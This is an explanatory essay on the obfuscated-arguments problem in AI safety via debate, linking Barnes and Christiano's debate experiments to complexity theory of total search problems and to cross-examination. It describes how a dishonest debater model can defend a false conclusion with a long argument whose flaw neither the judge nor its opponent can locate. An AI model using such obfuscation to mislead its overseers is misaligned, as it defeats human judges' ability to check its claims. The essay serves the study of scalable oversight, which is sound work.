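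A person can coherently think that each step of an argument is likely true and that the whole argument is false. David Makinson described a well-known version of this, the preface paradox, in 1965. An author has good reason to believe every statement in a book, but writes in the preface that the book no doubt contains mistakes. These beliefs contradict one another, though each seems reasonable. There is no contradiction if the beliefs are treated as probabilities. If the book makes 1,000 independent statements and the author is 99.9% sure of each, the chance that all of them are true is about 37%. The honest debater goes further than the author, because it is certain that there is a mistake. For that to be coherent, the chances of error in the separate steps must add up to at least 1. Eight steps with a 1/8 chance of error each meet this condition exactly, as do 1,024 steps with a 1/1,024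 chance each.

But a book without a single mistake could reasonably have the same preface. Similarly, a dishonest critic in a debate can say of a correct argument with 1,024 steps that each step is 99.9% likely to be right, that one of them must be wrong, and that it doesn't know which. An honest debater would say the same about an obfuscated argument. A step the judge checks at random will always be true in the correct argument, and will be true 1,023 times out of 1,024 in the obfuscated one, so the judge would usually have to check a large share of the steps to tell the two arguments apart.

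Barnes and Christiano found the same similarity in their physics debates. They drew up partial trees for two honest arguments to compare with the dishonest ones. Each tree already contained about 30 claims with less than half of it expanded. The largest disagreement over any leaf was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a leaf to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask. They also noted that the honest debater would probably lose if the judge examined one claim in the iceberg argument, because nobody had yet worked out how to support it well.

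Differences this small cause a further problem if the judge just rewards whichever estimate looks better. Suppose the right probability for a claim is 98% and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. The claim turns out to be true 98% of the time, and each time the dishonest debater's figure looks better. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored the debaters on the probabilities they gave, so that overconfidence would be penalized heavily in the rare cases when the claim was false. Some later protocols go further and use estimates instead of finding the flaw.

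The difficulty also arises in arguments that don't need every step to be true. Li and colleagues consider a debater who says that 50 out of 99 papers support some claim, where a majority is enough. If even one of the 50 doesn't support it, the majority disappears, so the critic has to check all 50. An honest debater with a majority of one would make an argument that looks the same. If the debater had said that two-thirds of the papers supported the claim when there was no majority, at least a sixth of all the papers would have been wrongly counted as support. The critic would then have at least a one-in-four chance of finding one by checking a single supposedly supportive paper at random.

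### Offering a separate proof

The honest debater can prove that 8,051 isn't prime without addressing the eight intervals, by presenting the primality test with a proof that the test is reliable. Barnes and Christiano set out this proof in two steps. First, some lemma L is true. Second, L implies that the test is always right when it identifies a number as composite (not prime).

Like the honest debater, the dishonest debater can say that it doesn't know which of the two steps is wrong, but that one must be, because its own argument about the intervals is sound. The judge then has two arguments for opposite conclusions, and each debater says there is an error somewhere in the other's. If the debaters keep expanding the steps, they always reach a statement that one calls true and the other calls very probably true.

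For 8,051, the judge can settle this by checking the whole honest argument, which consists of twenty small operations and a proof of Fermat's theorem that takes less than a page in a textbook. A reader of the 2020 post asked why a judge couldn't do the same for RSA-2048. This seems feasible, since the theorem is the same and a computer can do the longer arithmetic in an instant. Barnes and Christiano say they don't expect this particular example to cause trouble for debate and chose it because it is simple.

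A separate proof therefore helps when it is short enough to check in full, but the honest debater may not have one. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they couldn't, in any reasonable time, write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Experts rely on concepts that shorten the reasoning, and they trust those concepts because of long experience. To defend the answer in a debate, an expert has to replace the concepts with simpler steps. The resulting argument may be as long and as fragile as the dishonest one, and then the dishonest debater's reply works against it too.

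### Objecting to the kind of argument

The honest debater can also object that nobody should trust the kind of argument its opponent is making. This is a good objection in the factoring case, where the debater can explain that finding factors is known to be very hard and that checking a proof about a primality test isn't. If capable debaters have looked for a mistake in the proof and found none, there probably isn't one. But their failure to find a factor is very weak evidence that none exists, since they would have failed even if one did. Barnes and Christiano accept that this could persuade a judge, and that it might be possible to ban arguments of this kind.

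They considered two features that might distinguish obfuscated arguments in general, but honest arguments can have both. First, an obfuscated argument doesn't match the way the debater came to its belief. An honest debater's argument may not match either, because it has to spell out for the judge what the debater worked out by intuition or with a trick. Second, obfuscated arguments are long and complicated, with many possible errors, any one of which would invalidate them. Honest arguments can be like that too. Mathematicians have also believed incorrect proofs for years, so even experts in a field that demands explicit proof can't always tell a bad argument from a good one by looking.

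A commenter proposed that the honest debater respond by starting a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but expected the honest debater's reasons to be hard to defend. A physicist who has solved many problems may sense that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean. That sense may be reliable, but it comes from patterns across past cases, and Barnes thought debate probably works badly for this sort of knowledge. The dishonest debater only needs the judge to see nothing wrong, so an expert opponent who is suspicious still has to explain why.

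If the judge rejected arguments because of an expert's unexplained suspicion, a dishonest critic could claim to be suspicious of any long, correct argument. But obfuscated arguments would win if the judge always ignored such suspicion. The prover-estimator protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025 rejects any argument, true or false, in which small errors in the subclaims could overturn the conclusion. An honest debater then has to find an argument for the same conclusion that is less sensitive to such errors, if there is one.

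### How far bounded debaters can go

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater would have the resources to verify. In terms of complexity classes, they wrote that debate reaches only MA when the debaters run in polynomial time. Debate had reached PSPACE for debaters with unlimited computing power, and they had extended this to a still larger class by adding cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent.

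MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin has unlimited computing power but may be lying. Arthur has only polynomial time, though he can toss coins and use the results in his calculations. Merlin sends Arthur one proof, of polynomial length, that the answer to some question is yes, and Arthur decides whether to accept it. The question belongs to MA if Arthur has a method of checking that meets two conditions:

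- If the answer is yes, there is a proof that Arthur accepts with a probability of at least 2/3.
- If the answer is no, Arthur accepts any proof with a probability of at most 1/3.

Arthur can make the chance of a mistake as small as he likes by repeating the check with new coin tosses and taking the majority result. If he uses no coins and makes no mistakes, the definition becomes that of NP. MA contains NP, and many theorists expect the two to be equal. PSPACE contains both and is probably much larger.

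The length of the argument limits debate to MA. A debater that runs in polynomial time can write out only polynomially many steps. It can be sure of finding a flaw in an argument of about that length because it can read every step. In a tree with exponentially many leaves, it can find a flaw only if it can tell at each split which side is wrong, and in an obfuscated argument it can't. So the judge can rely on the debater to expose flaws only in arguments that the debater could have written out in full. Such arguments can be handled in MA, where Merlin sends the argument and Arthur checks its steps.

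One reader suggested a protocol that does this. Both debaters start by writing detailed arguments in language the judge can follow. Each then quotes passages from the other's text that contradict one another or lack support. Barnes answered that this would work and was close to how she expected people to run debates in practice, but that it would give MA rather than the PSPACE they had once hoped for. Barnes and Christiano see little need for an elaborate debate when there is enough computing power to check every step. Each side could write its whole proof, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read both.

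They offer the limit as an analogy, without a formal proof, and it doesn't cover every large argument. They make an exception for arguments whose conclusion could be false only if many steps were flawed, since a debater could find one of those flaws by checking steps at random. The limit also doesn't affect the factoring example. A computer can verify in polynomial time that RSA-2048 isn't prime, so that conclusion is well within MA, even though finding the false step in the opposing argument remains infeasible.

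Under this limit, debate may still let people check arguments too long for them to read, but perhaps only if those arguments are short compared with the computation used to train the model. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions couldn't be justified by arguments that short, or by arguments robust enough to qualify for the exception. They thought researchers could either look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find the flaws, or find grounds for trusting what a model has learned from its data without having it argue each case.

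## Finding the false step as a total search problem

The argument that RSA-2048 is prime has about 10³⁰⁸ leaves, but each is only the claim that some number i doesn't divide it. A short program can print any leaf on request, so a debater can state the whole argument by handing over the program. Given such a program, which prints step i of a very long argument, the honest debater must find an i whose step is invalid.

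### The input and the answer

*Towards a Unified Complexity Theory of Total Functions* (Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2017) uses a Boolean circuit as the program. A circuit with n input bits represents a proof with 2ⁿ lines. Given a line number, it outputs the statement on that line and the numbers of the earlier lines from which the statement supposedly follows. When n is 100, the proof has about 10³⁰ lines, though the circuit may have only a few thousand gates.

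The answer is an n-bit line number. The judge can check it quickly, even if finding it took years, by running the circuit on that line and the lines it cites, and then testing whether the inference follows one of the allowed rules.

The class FNP contains the search problems whose solutions are short and easy to check. Harsha, Mitropolsky and Rosen (2022), in *Downward Self-Reducibility in TFNP*, define a search problem as a set R of pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is a solution to it. The problem belongs to FNP if it meets two conditions:

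- The length of every solution is at most a fixed polynomial in the length of x.
- A polynomial-time algorithm can tell whether any given pair belongs to R.

A search problem is total if every input has at least one solution. TFNP is the class of total problems in FNP.

The WrongProof problem that Fleming and colleagues study is easy because its input is the entire written proof. When the input is a circuit instead, scanning the proof can take exponentially long.

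### Guaranteed flaws and promised flaws

Suppose the last line of a proof is a contradiction, such as "0 = 1", and the rules are sound, meaning that they never lead from true statements to a false one. The last line is false, so the proof has a first false line. Every line it cites comes earlier and is therefore true, so no sound rule could have produced it, and that step is invalid. The search for an invalid step is total because such a step must exist, which anyone can see from the last line without understanding the subject of the proof.

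In a debate, the dishonest debater is more likely to conclude that a number is prime or that a drug is safe. An argument for such a conclusion isn't guaranteed to contain a flaw. If the conclusion is true and every step is valid, the search has no solution. The honest debater knows independently that the conclusion is false, but there may be no quick way to check this. Computer scientists call this a promise problem, because the searcher may assume that the input meets a condition without anyone having to verify it.

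The honest debater can turn the promise into a guarantee by adding its own proof of the opposite conclusion. The two proofs contradict each other, so at least one step in them is invalid. The judge also needs a reason to think the invalid step isn't in the honest debater's proof, so this works best when that proof is short enough to check in full, as it is for 8,051.

Without a guarantee that an invalid step exists, the search can be much harder. For any logical formula φ, Goldberg and Papadimitriou construct a circuit-generated proof that no assignment of true and false makes φ true. The proof is meant to rule out the assignments one at a time. If φ has no satisfying assignment, every step is valid. Otherwise, at least one step is invalid, and any invalid step reveals a satisfying assignment.

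Deciding whether a formula has a satisfying assignment, known as SAT, is the standard NP-complete problem, so an efficient method for it would give efficient methods for everything in NP. An efficient flaw-finder that worked whenever a proof's conclusion was false would provide such a method. Someone could run it on the proof for any formula φ and check whether its answer revealed a satisfying assignment. If it didn't, φ would have none. Finding a flaw is therefore NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even when the conclusion is promised to be false.

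### Why a guaranteed search is probably not NP-hard

Around 1990, Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou proved that if any problem in TFNP is NP-hard, then NP = coNP. The class coNP contains the yes-or-no questions whose "no" answers have short, checkable witnesses. If NP and coNP were equal, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short witness that it is unsatisfiable. Most theorists doubt this, because the obvious way to show that no assignment works is to try them all.

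To see why the result holds, suppose that SAT reduces to some total problem R. Then a fast translation f turns formulas into inputs of R, and a fast translation g turns any solution back into either a satisfying assignment or the verdict that none exists. Now take a formula φ with no satisfying assignment.

1. Since R is total, the input f(φ) has a solution y, and y is short and easy to check.
2. When g is applied to y, it must give the verdict "no satisfying assignment", because there is no assignment for it to give.
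3. Anyone who receives y can compute f(φ), check that y solves it, and apply g to get the verdict. So y is a short witness that φ is unsatisfiable.

This works for every unsatisfiable formula, so NP = coNP. If the reduction queries R more than once, the witness is the list of all the answers.

The result also limits how often an honest debater can replace a promise with a guarantee. Goldberg and Papadimitriou point out that there is probably no general way to construct a circuit-generated proof that a formula is satisfiable, to pair with their proof that it is unsatisfiable. If there were, the two proofs would always contradict each other, so one would contain an invalid step. For an unsatisfiable formula, that step would have to be in the new proof, and it would be a short witness of unsatisfiability.

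So if the honest debater can exhibit a contradiction, finding the flaw is almost certainly not NP-hard, but it can still be infeasible. Factoring, for example, is a total problem if "prime" counts as the answer for numbers with no factors to find, and much of today's encryption depends on factoring being hard. To argue that guaranteed flaws are hard to find, theorists therefore have to assume that problems like factoring are hard instead of relying on NP-hardness.

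### What a proof of existence can give the searcher

Some proofs that a solution exists also provide a way to find it. Logicians study this with bounded arithmetic, a family of theories that allow only limited kinds of reasoning. *Metamathematics of Resolution Lower Bounds* (Li, Li and Ren, 2024) describes a theorem of Samuel Buss about a weak theory called S¹₂. If S¹₂ proves that every input to a search problem in FNP has a solution, then some polynomial-time algorithm finds one.

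Fleming and colleagues mention that S¹₂ cannot prove the AKS primality test correct unless factoring is easy. The test decides in polynomial time whether a number is prime. If S¹₂ could prove that the test is always right, it could also prove that every number above 1 that fails the test has a factor other than 1 and itself. Buss's theorem would turn that proof into a fast factoring algorithm.

The same applies to an honest debater that can prove its opponent's argument contains a flaw. If the proof covers every argument of that kind and needs only the reasoning in S¹₂, the debater can also find the flaw efficiently. The debater has difficulty when the proof uses stronger reasoning.

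### Five reasons why a solution exists

TFNP probably has no complete problem, meaning one to which all the others reduce. Researchers instead group its problems by the principle that guarantees a solution. Goldberg and Papadimitriou list five main classes.

| Class | Principle | What to find |
|---|---|---|
| PPP | If there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons share a hole. | Two pigeons in one hole |
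| PPAD | A directed graph with an unbalanced node has another one. | Another unbalanced node |
| PPADS | A directed graph with an unbalanced node has one unbalanced the opposite way. | A node of that kind |
| PPA | A graph with a node of odd degree has another one. | Another node of odd degree |
| PLS | A directed graph without cycles has a sink. | A node with no way out |

A node is unbalanced if different numbers of arrows enter and leave it, and its degree is the number of edges that touch it. In these problems the graph or the set of pigeons is exponentially large, and a circuit describes it by computing, for example, a given node's neighbors. Each principle is easy to prove, but the proof gives no efficient way to find the object it guarantees. The best-known complete problem for PPAD is finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, a pair of strategies that neither player gains by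 changing alone.

PPAD lies inside both PPA and PPADS, and PPADS lies inside PPP. Thapen (2024), in *How to fit large complexity classes into TFNP*, notes that no other inclusions among the five classes hold relative to suitable oracles. This is evidence, though not proof, that the classes differ.

All five principles can fail for infinite structures. For example, if every whole number has an arrow to the next, there are no cycles and no sink. Goldberg and Papadimitriou explain this with a 1930 theorem by Jacques Herbrand. If a principle of this general form also held for infinite structures, a fixed list of candidates would always include a solution, and a computer could try them all.

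### Wrong Proof

Goldberg and Papadimitriou wanted a single problem that covered all five classes, so they defined Wrong Proof. Its input is a circuit-generated proof in which two known lines contradict each other, and the task is to find an invalid step, meaning a line that doesn't follow in the way the circuit specifies. They define PTFNP, for "provable TFNP", as the class of all search problems that reduce to Wrong Proof.

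The exact class depends on the proof system. Theirs, Q-EFF, allows statements with "for every" and "there is", and a line can define a new function for later lines to use. A proof can therefore define exponentially many functions, each in terms of the one before.

They show that PTFNP contains PPP, PPA and PLS, and therefore also PPAD and PPADS. They acknowledge that this result was implicit in earlier work on bounded arithmetic. Factoring is also in PTFNP. An efficient method for finding the invalid step in any such proof would therefore give efficient ways to factor large numbers and find Nash equilibria.

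Each of the three reductions produces a proof in two halves. The first half correctly proves that the original search has a solution. The second half is a supposed proof that there is no solution, consisting of a claim for each candidate that it fails. The halves contradict each other, and any invalid step is in the second half, at a candidate that works.

### Five pigeons in four holes

To see how the reduction works for PPP, suppose the function f₅ puts five pigeons in four holes, as in the second column of this table.

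| Pigeon | Hole under f₅ | Hole under f₄ | Hole under f₃ | Hole under f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | | |
| 5 | 3 | | | |

The first half of the proof shrinks the problem. To get f₄ from f₅, it removes pigeon 5 and hole 4. Pigeon 3 was in hole 4, so it moves to hole 3, where pigeon 5 had been. The next step removes pigeon 4 and hole 3, and pigeons 1 and 3 move to pigeon 4's old place in hole 2. The last step removes pigeon 3 and hole 2. Pigeon 1 was also in hole 2, so it can't take pigeon 3's place and moves to hole 1 instead.

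Two pigeons are left with only one hole, so they must share it. The proof then works back up, showing at each step that if two pigeons share a hole in the smaller arrangement, two also share one in the larger. In this example, pigeons 1 and 2 share a hole under f₂, and pigeons 1 and 3 share one under both f₃ and f₄. But pigeon 3 is in hole 3 under f₄ only because it took pigeon 5's place, so the pair sharing a hole under f₅ is 1 and 5.

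The second half claims that no two pigeons share a hole and goes through the pairs. For pigeons 1 and 2, it computes holes 3 and 1 and correctly states that the holes differ. For pigeons 1 and 5, it computes hole 3 for both but still states that the holes differ. This is the invalid step, and its line number identifies the collision.

In the full problem there are 2ⁿ pigeons and a circuit that computes each one's hole. A pigeon sent to a forbidden hole also counts as a solution. When n is 100, there are about 10³⁰ pigeons and 10⁶⁰ ordered pairs. A debater can tell that the second half contains a flaw by counting pigeons and holes. The first half doesn't help the debater find the flaw, because its lines establish only that some two pigeons collide. To follow a collision back up as in the table, the debater would have to work through about 10³⁰ functions.

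The reductions for the other two classes shrink the problem in similar ways. For PPA, the input is a pairing of an even number of people that leaves person 1 alone, so someone else must be alone too. Each step removes the last two people and, if both had partners among those who remain, pairs the partners with each other. For PLS, the input gives a path through numbered points that never moves to a lower number, and each step lowers by one the highest number the path may reach.

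### Related problems and certificates

Wrong Proof may be harder than necessary to cover the five classes. Thapen defines a class through a game in which an Adversary claims it can answer any PSPACE question. A polynomial-time Inspector questions it. The Adversary may lie, as long as its answers don't immediately violate certain basic rules. A search problem belongs to the class if the Inspector can always get a solution from the exchange, much as Pavel could use Sam's lies to convict him. The class contains PLS, PPA and PPP, and Thapen thinks it is plausibly weaker than Wrong Proof.

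The logician Jan Krajíček came up with the idea of describing a huge proof with a small circuit, and called such proofs implicit. Krajíček (2015), in *Consistency of circuit evaluation, extended resolution and total NP search problems*, uses them to build another total search problem. His implicit proofs come with a certificate, a second proof, written out in full, that every line the circuit outputs is valid. A judge can check the certificate without looking at any of those lines.

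Requiring a certificate for every long argument would keep out obfuscated arguments, because no sound system can certify a proof of something false. But it would also keep out correct arguments for which the honest debater has no short certificate. Fleming and colleagues showed in June 2026 that one version of this method, implicit resolution, is equivalent in strength to G₁, an established system for reasoning about statements that begin with "there is". Theorists believe that G₁ is stronger than extended Frege, already one of the strongest standard systems for propositional logic.

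### Proofs that are too short to be right

A proof can also contain a flaw when its conclusion is true. In 1985, Armin Haken proved that every resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle is exponentially long. If someone offers a much shorter one, it must contain an invalid step, even though the principle is true. Li, Li and Ren study the problem of finding that step, which they call a refuter problem. The search is total exactly when the lower bound on proof length is true.

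Even a "short" proof here can have exponentially many lines, so the searcher looks up individual lines as needed. The difficulty depends on whether the proof is too narrow or too short. If it is too narrow, meaning that its clauses each contain too few variables, the search is PLS-complete for the pigeonhole principle (written with short clauses) and for another standard family of formulas. If the proof has too few lines, the search is complete for a larger class, rwPHP(PLS).

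The class rwPHP(PLS) combines local search (PLS) with a fact about compression. Suppose one program compresses each of 2N files into one of N codes, and another expands codes back into files. The N codes can expand to at most N different files, so at least half the original files don't come back unchanged. Finding one of these is a total search problem, and a file picked at random is a solution at least half the time. In rwPHP(PLS), compressing a file can require solving a PLS problem.

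To find an error in a proof with too few lines, Li, Li and Ren fix some of its variables at random. For most choices every clause becomes narrow, and the search for an invalid step in a narrow proof is in PLS. They shorten any clause that is still too wide, which can create an error that wasn't in the original proof. But a choice that leaves a clause too wide has an unusually short description, so the compression principle guarantees that some choice leaves every clause narrow. They also prove that, under a mild technical condition, the refuter problem for *any* lower bound on the number of lines in a resolution proof is at least as hard as rwPHP(PLS).

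They compare this with a version of Wrong Proof for resolution in which the searcher also has an assignment that supposedly satisfies all the original clauses. The searcher can then walk back from the final contradiction through false lines, as the debater with the work rota did. When the proof is exponentially long, the walk can be too, and the problem is PLS-complete. A flaw must exist here because resolution is sound, whereas in a refuter problem the guarantee comes from a theorem that may have been difficult to prove. *The Proof Analysis Problem* (2025) cites only one earlier attempt, from 1990, to formalize lower bounds on proof length in this way.

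Refuter problems also exist for circuits. Given a circuit too small to compute some function correctly, the task is to find an input on which it gives the wrong answer. *Total Search Problems in ZPP* (2025) discusses circuits of a restricted type meant to decide whether most of their input bits are 1. Theorists have known for nearly 40 years that small circuits of this type get many inputs wrong, so trying inputs at random will turn up an error. Yet the paper reports no useful upper bound that places the search in a known subclass of TFNP. *Approximate Counting and the Provability of Combinatorial Principles* (November 2026) showed that another refuter problem, Refuter(Yao), is equivalent to the plain compression problem, so an efficient method for either would solve both.

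### Searching by recursion

Debate works by reducing a large dispute to a smaller one, so an honest debater might hope to find flaws in the same way. Harsha and colleagues study search problems that are downward self-reducible, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve any input with the help of an oracle that solves strictly smaller inputs.

One example is a trail through 2ⁿ numbered huts. The sign at each hut points either to a hut with a higher number or back to the same hut, and the task is to find where a trail ends. The searcher first asks the oracle about the lower half of the huts. The oracle returns either an end there or a hut whose sign points into the upper half. In the second case, the searcher asks about the upper half, starting from where the trail enters it.

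Harsha and colleagues prove that every downward self-reducible problem in TFNP is in PLS. Without an oracle, the recursion can solve each smaller problem by splitting it further. At any moment, a short record can list the open subproblems and the solutions found so far. Solutions in TFNP are easy to check, so anyone can check this record and then work out the next one. The records form a path that never loops and ends at the answer, so solving the problem means finding the end of a path, as in PLS. But the path can be very long. If each problem splits into two smaller ones, and this continues for 100 levels, the path has about 10³⁰ records.

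Recursion therefore probably can't locate flaws in general. If Wrong Proof were downward self-reducible, it would be in PLS, and so would everything that reduces to it, including PPP and PPA. The oracle results suggest that neither class lies inside PLS. In practice, a debater who cuts a proof in half can't tell in advance whether the first half contains a flaw, and if it doesn't, it isn't a valid input to the same search.

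Harsha and colleagues prove a stronger result for problems with exactly one solution. Any such problem that is downward self-reducible belongs to UEOPL, one of the smallest known subclasses of TFNP. This applies to factoring because each number has only one prime factorization. If factoring a number were easy given the factorizations of all smaller numbers, factoring would be in UEOPL. Nobody has placed factoring even in the larger class PPAD, and Harsha and colleagues take their result as evidence that factoring has no such recursive method.

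### Where debate doesn't fit

TFNP requires a fixed, fast test of whether a step is invalid, but a human judge may be unsure or may answer differently on another day. Treating the judge as an oracle gives every question a definite answer, but the guarantee that a false argument contains an invalid step also requires those answers to be consistent with one another. Suppose a judge accepts that 10,000 grains of sand make a heap, and that removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. After 9,999 steps, the judge has to call a single grain a heap. This conclusion is absurd, but the judge wouldn't reject any of the steps. Similarly, an argument whose steps are each very slightly doubtful can reach a false conclusion without containing a step that anyone would call invalid.

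A judge can check a leaf of an argument tree, but the honest debater usually has to dispute larger subclaims first, and these may have no quick test. Thapen also works with a class called TFΣ₂ᵖ, in which every input still has a solution but checking one is a coNP question. A short counterexample is enough to refute a wrong answer, but there may be no short way to confirm a right one. For example, if four pigeons go into five holes, at least one hole is empty. Someone who says that hole 5 is empty can be refuted by pointing to one pigeon in it, but to confirm the claim the judge has to check where all four went.

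A debater that calls a subclaim false is often in this position. For example, the subclaim that some number in a range divides N is false only if no number in the range does. The opponent can refute the objection by naming a divisor, but the judge can't quickly confirm that there isn't one. Other subclaims have more layers, such as the claim that some plan will succeed whatever a competitor does. To show this is false, the debater needs a successful response to every possible plan, and each response may itself be open to dispute. TFNP describes the search for a false leaf at the bottom of such a tree, but not the choices the honest debater has to make on the way down.

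## Whether the dishonest debater must know where its flaw is

In the factoring example, neither debater can find the false step, even though one of them wrote the argument. In other cases, a debater who defends a false conclusion knows where they put the error and could reveal it under questioning. Some debate rules depend on this.

### How the flaw got into the argument

Suppose a dishonest debater multiplies two large primes, p and q, and claims that the product N is prime. *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (Bellare and Goldreich, 1992) describes a user, Alice, who sets up a secure login with a number made this way. The debater then argues interval by interval, as in the 8,051 example, that N has no factor. The debater planted this flaw and knows p and q, so it knows which interval the false claim is about.

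Now suppose that a computer with no network connection picks the primes and prints only N, and that someone then destroys the computer. A debater that sees N can run a primality test and learn that N isn't prime. It can still write the same argument, word for word, because it doesn't need to know p or q to write "no factor" beside every interval. But this time nobody, including the debater, knows which interval has the false label.

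A flaw can also be unknown to everyone but discoverable with more computation. Nobody had found the factors of RSA-896 until its record factorization in September 2026. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two primes. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), finding them took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work that one graphics processor would do in 30 years. The smaller prime is less than 1% below the square root of RSA-896. Suppose a debater had argued in August that RSA-896 was prime by dividing the numbers up to its square root into 100 equal intervals and claiming, one interval at a time, that none contained a factor. The false step would have been the last one. Neither debater could have known this in August, though they could have looked it up by October.

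The amount of computation needed to find a flaw changes over time. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents found a way to factor 1,024-bit numbers with less computation. A flaw that no debater can find this year may therefore be possible to find in a few years, though only with a lot of computation.

### Spreading an error without knowing where it lands

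A debater can also introduce an error without knowing which steps will end up wrong. *Writeup*, a 2020 progress report on debate research at OpenAI by Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues, gives a method for problems that involve counting. The debaters can count exactly in short ranges but usually have only rough estimates for longer ones.

Suppose both debaters know that a long range contains exactly 5,000 of the items they are counting, and the dishonest debater claims 5,008. It needs a figure for each half. Its honest estimates, 2,480 and 2,510, add up to 4,990. This is 18 short of its claim, so it adds 9 to each and claims 2,489 and 2,519. It knows these figures are 8 too high in total, but not how the error divides between them. The first might be 3 too high and the second 5, or one of them might be exactly right.

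The dishonest debater then splits each half in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 short ranges, and the claimed figures for them still add up to 8 too many. If the estimates are good, only about eight of the figures are wrong. The honest debater has the same estimates, so it has to guess which half to dispute in each round and has only about a 1-in-128 chance of ending at a wrong figure.

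Something similar happened by accident in a debate about whether one of two pipes would squirt water further than the other. Barnes was playing both sides. She believed that without friction the jets had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But by the Bernoulli principle, pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, and this seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure and a longer jet. Barnes was fairly sure that this argument was wrong, but she couldn't point to the mistake, whether she was arguing as the honest debater or the dishonest one.

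### What it means to know a flaw

A debater may hide what it knows, so a definition of "knows" can't rely on what the debater admits. Cryptographers define knowledge through a proof of knowledge, in which a prover tries to convince a verifier that it knows a witness for an input x, such as a factor of x. Bellare and Goldreich use a knowledge extractor, an algorithm that can question the prover repeatedly and return to any earlier point in the conversation to continue it differently. Let p(x) be the probability that the prover convinces the verifier, and let κ(x), the knowledge error, be roughly the probability that a prover without a witness could do so. Whenever p(x) is greater than κ(x), the extractor must output a witness in at most |x|ᶜ / (p(x) − κ(x)) expected steps, where |x| is the length of x and c is a constant. A prover therefore counts as knowing a witness if an efficient algorithm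 could compute one by questioning it.

In a debate, the witness is the false step. Suppose the debater and the extractor both run in polynomial time, and the debater has seen only N. Together they form a polynomial-time algorithm, which factors N if the extractor can get the false step from the debater. So if factoring such numbers is hard, no efficient way of questioning this debater can reveal the flaw in its argument.

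The same reasoning doesn't protect a debater that chose p and q, since it already has the factors, but questioning may not reveal them. Bellare and Goldreich's definition covers only knowledge that a prover's answers demonstrate, and a debater that says "no factor" about every interval gives the same answers whether or not it knows p and q.

### Questioning a saved copy

Barnes and her colleagues introduced cross-examination to deal with a debater that changes what its claims mean. In one example from *Writeup*, the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). Suppose it says that there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the honest debater disputes the first claim, the three primes are 2, 3 and 5. If it disputes the second, the two primes are 5 and 7. Each claim is true as the dishonest debater reads it, but the total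 counts 5 twice, which a judge who examines only one of the claims won't notice.

In cross-examination, the opponent can question a copy of a debater from immediately after it made a statement. The question and the answer can each be up to 200 characters. The copy hasn't seen anything that happened later, so it can't tell which claim is under dispute. The opponent can ask the same question several times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show the judge.

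In this debate, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means, and the copy answers "greater than 5 and at most 10." The only prime in that range is 7, so the claim that there are two is false, and the honest debater disputes it. If the copy had included 5 in both ranges, the honest debater would have disputed the inference from the two claims to the total. If the copy had given different answers at different times, the honest debater could have shown the judge the contradiction.

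The problem first came up in a debate about a melting iceberg with an air bubble inside. The dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the air in one part of the argument and only the ice in another. Barnes explained to Filan that a saved copy of the debater has to either pick one meaning or answer at random, and that asking a few times is enough to expose random answers.

A debater might instead avoid committing itself, for example by replying that the question is badly framed. The opponent can then quote this reply if the debater later relies on the claim. Barnes and her colleagues were hopeful about this approach but thought that a mix of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat cross-examination.

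Cross-examination also helps with computations whose full state is too long for the judge to read. A debater can describe the midpoint of such a computation only vaguely, and the description may fit exponentially many states. The honest debater can't tell which half to dispute until it knows which state its opponent means. Cross-examination lets it ask a copy of its opponent from the start of the debate for any single bit of any state. If the copy would usually give the same answer about each bit, the dishonest debater has in effect committed itself to a whole computation. An honest debater with unlimited computing power can then find the false step by repeated halving. This extends debate to NEXP, a larger class that includes questions whose witnesses are exponentially long.

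People can't save copies of themselves, so the researchers proposed substitutes for use in debates between humans. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer about an opponent's statement can return to the round in which the opponent made it. The opponent confirms the answer, and they replay the debate from there. This requires good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back. In another, which the researchers hadn't tested, each debater has a partner outside the room who sees the debate only up to the disputed statement and answers the same question.

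The researchers also worried that cross-examination could make training unstable. A dishonest debater needs its answers to match those of its saved copies but be unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy of the same model. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of one another. Teammates lose if they choose different moves, and they cannot agree on a move in secret. The researchers thought this game had no equilibrium.

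### Why questioning misses an unknown flaw

Cross-examination works partly because the honest debater can predict the answers. Barnes told Filan that the two debaters would be copies of one model and would share activations, the values the model computes internally as it runs. If the dishonest debater knows p and q, the honest debater should therefore know them too. The honest debater can then choose the interval that contains the factor, and the judge can confirm the factor with one division. Without this shared knowledge, every copy of a debater that had planted its flaw could answer that there was no factor, and the answers would never conflict.

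A debater that doesn't know where its flaw is can't reveal the location. Suppose it has seen only N and has written "no factor" beside every interval. Each saved copy will say the same about any interval, however often the opponent asks, so the debater commits itself to every detail of its argument without contradicting itself. According to *Writeup*, the honest debater can easily focus on the flaw once the dishonest debater has committed itself in this way. But that assumes the honest debater can recognize the flaw on seeing it, and here it can't. Barnes and Christiano reported in December 2020 that their rules, which by then included cross-examination, didn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

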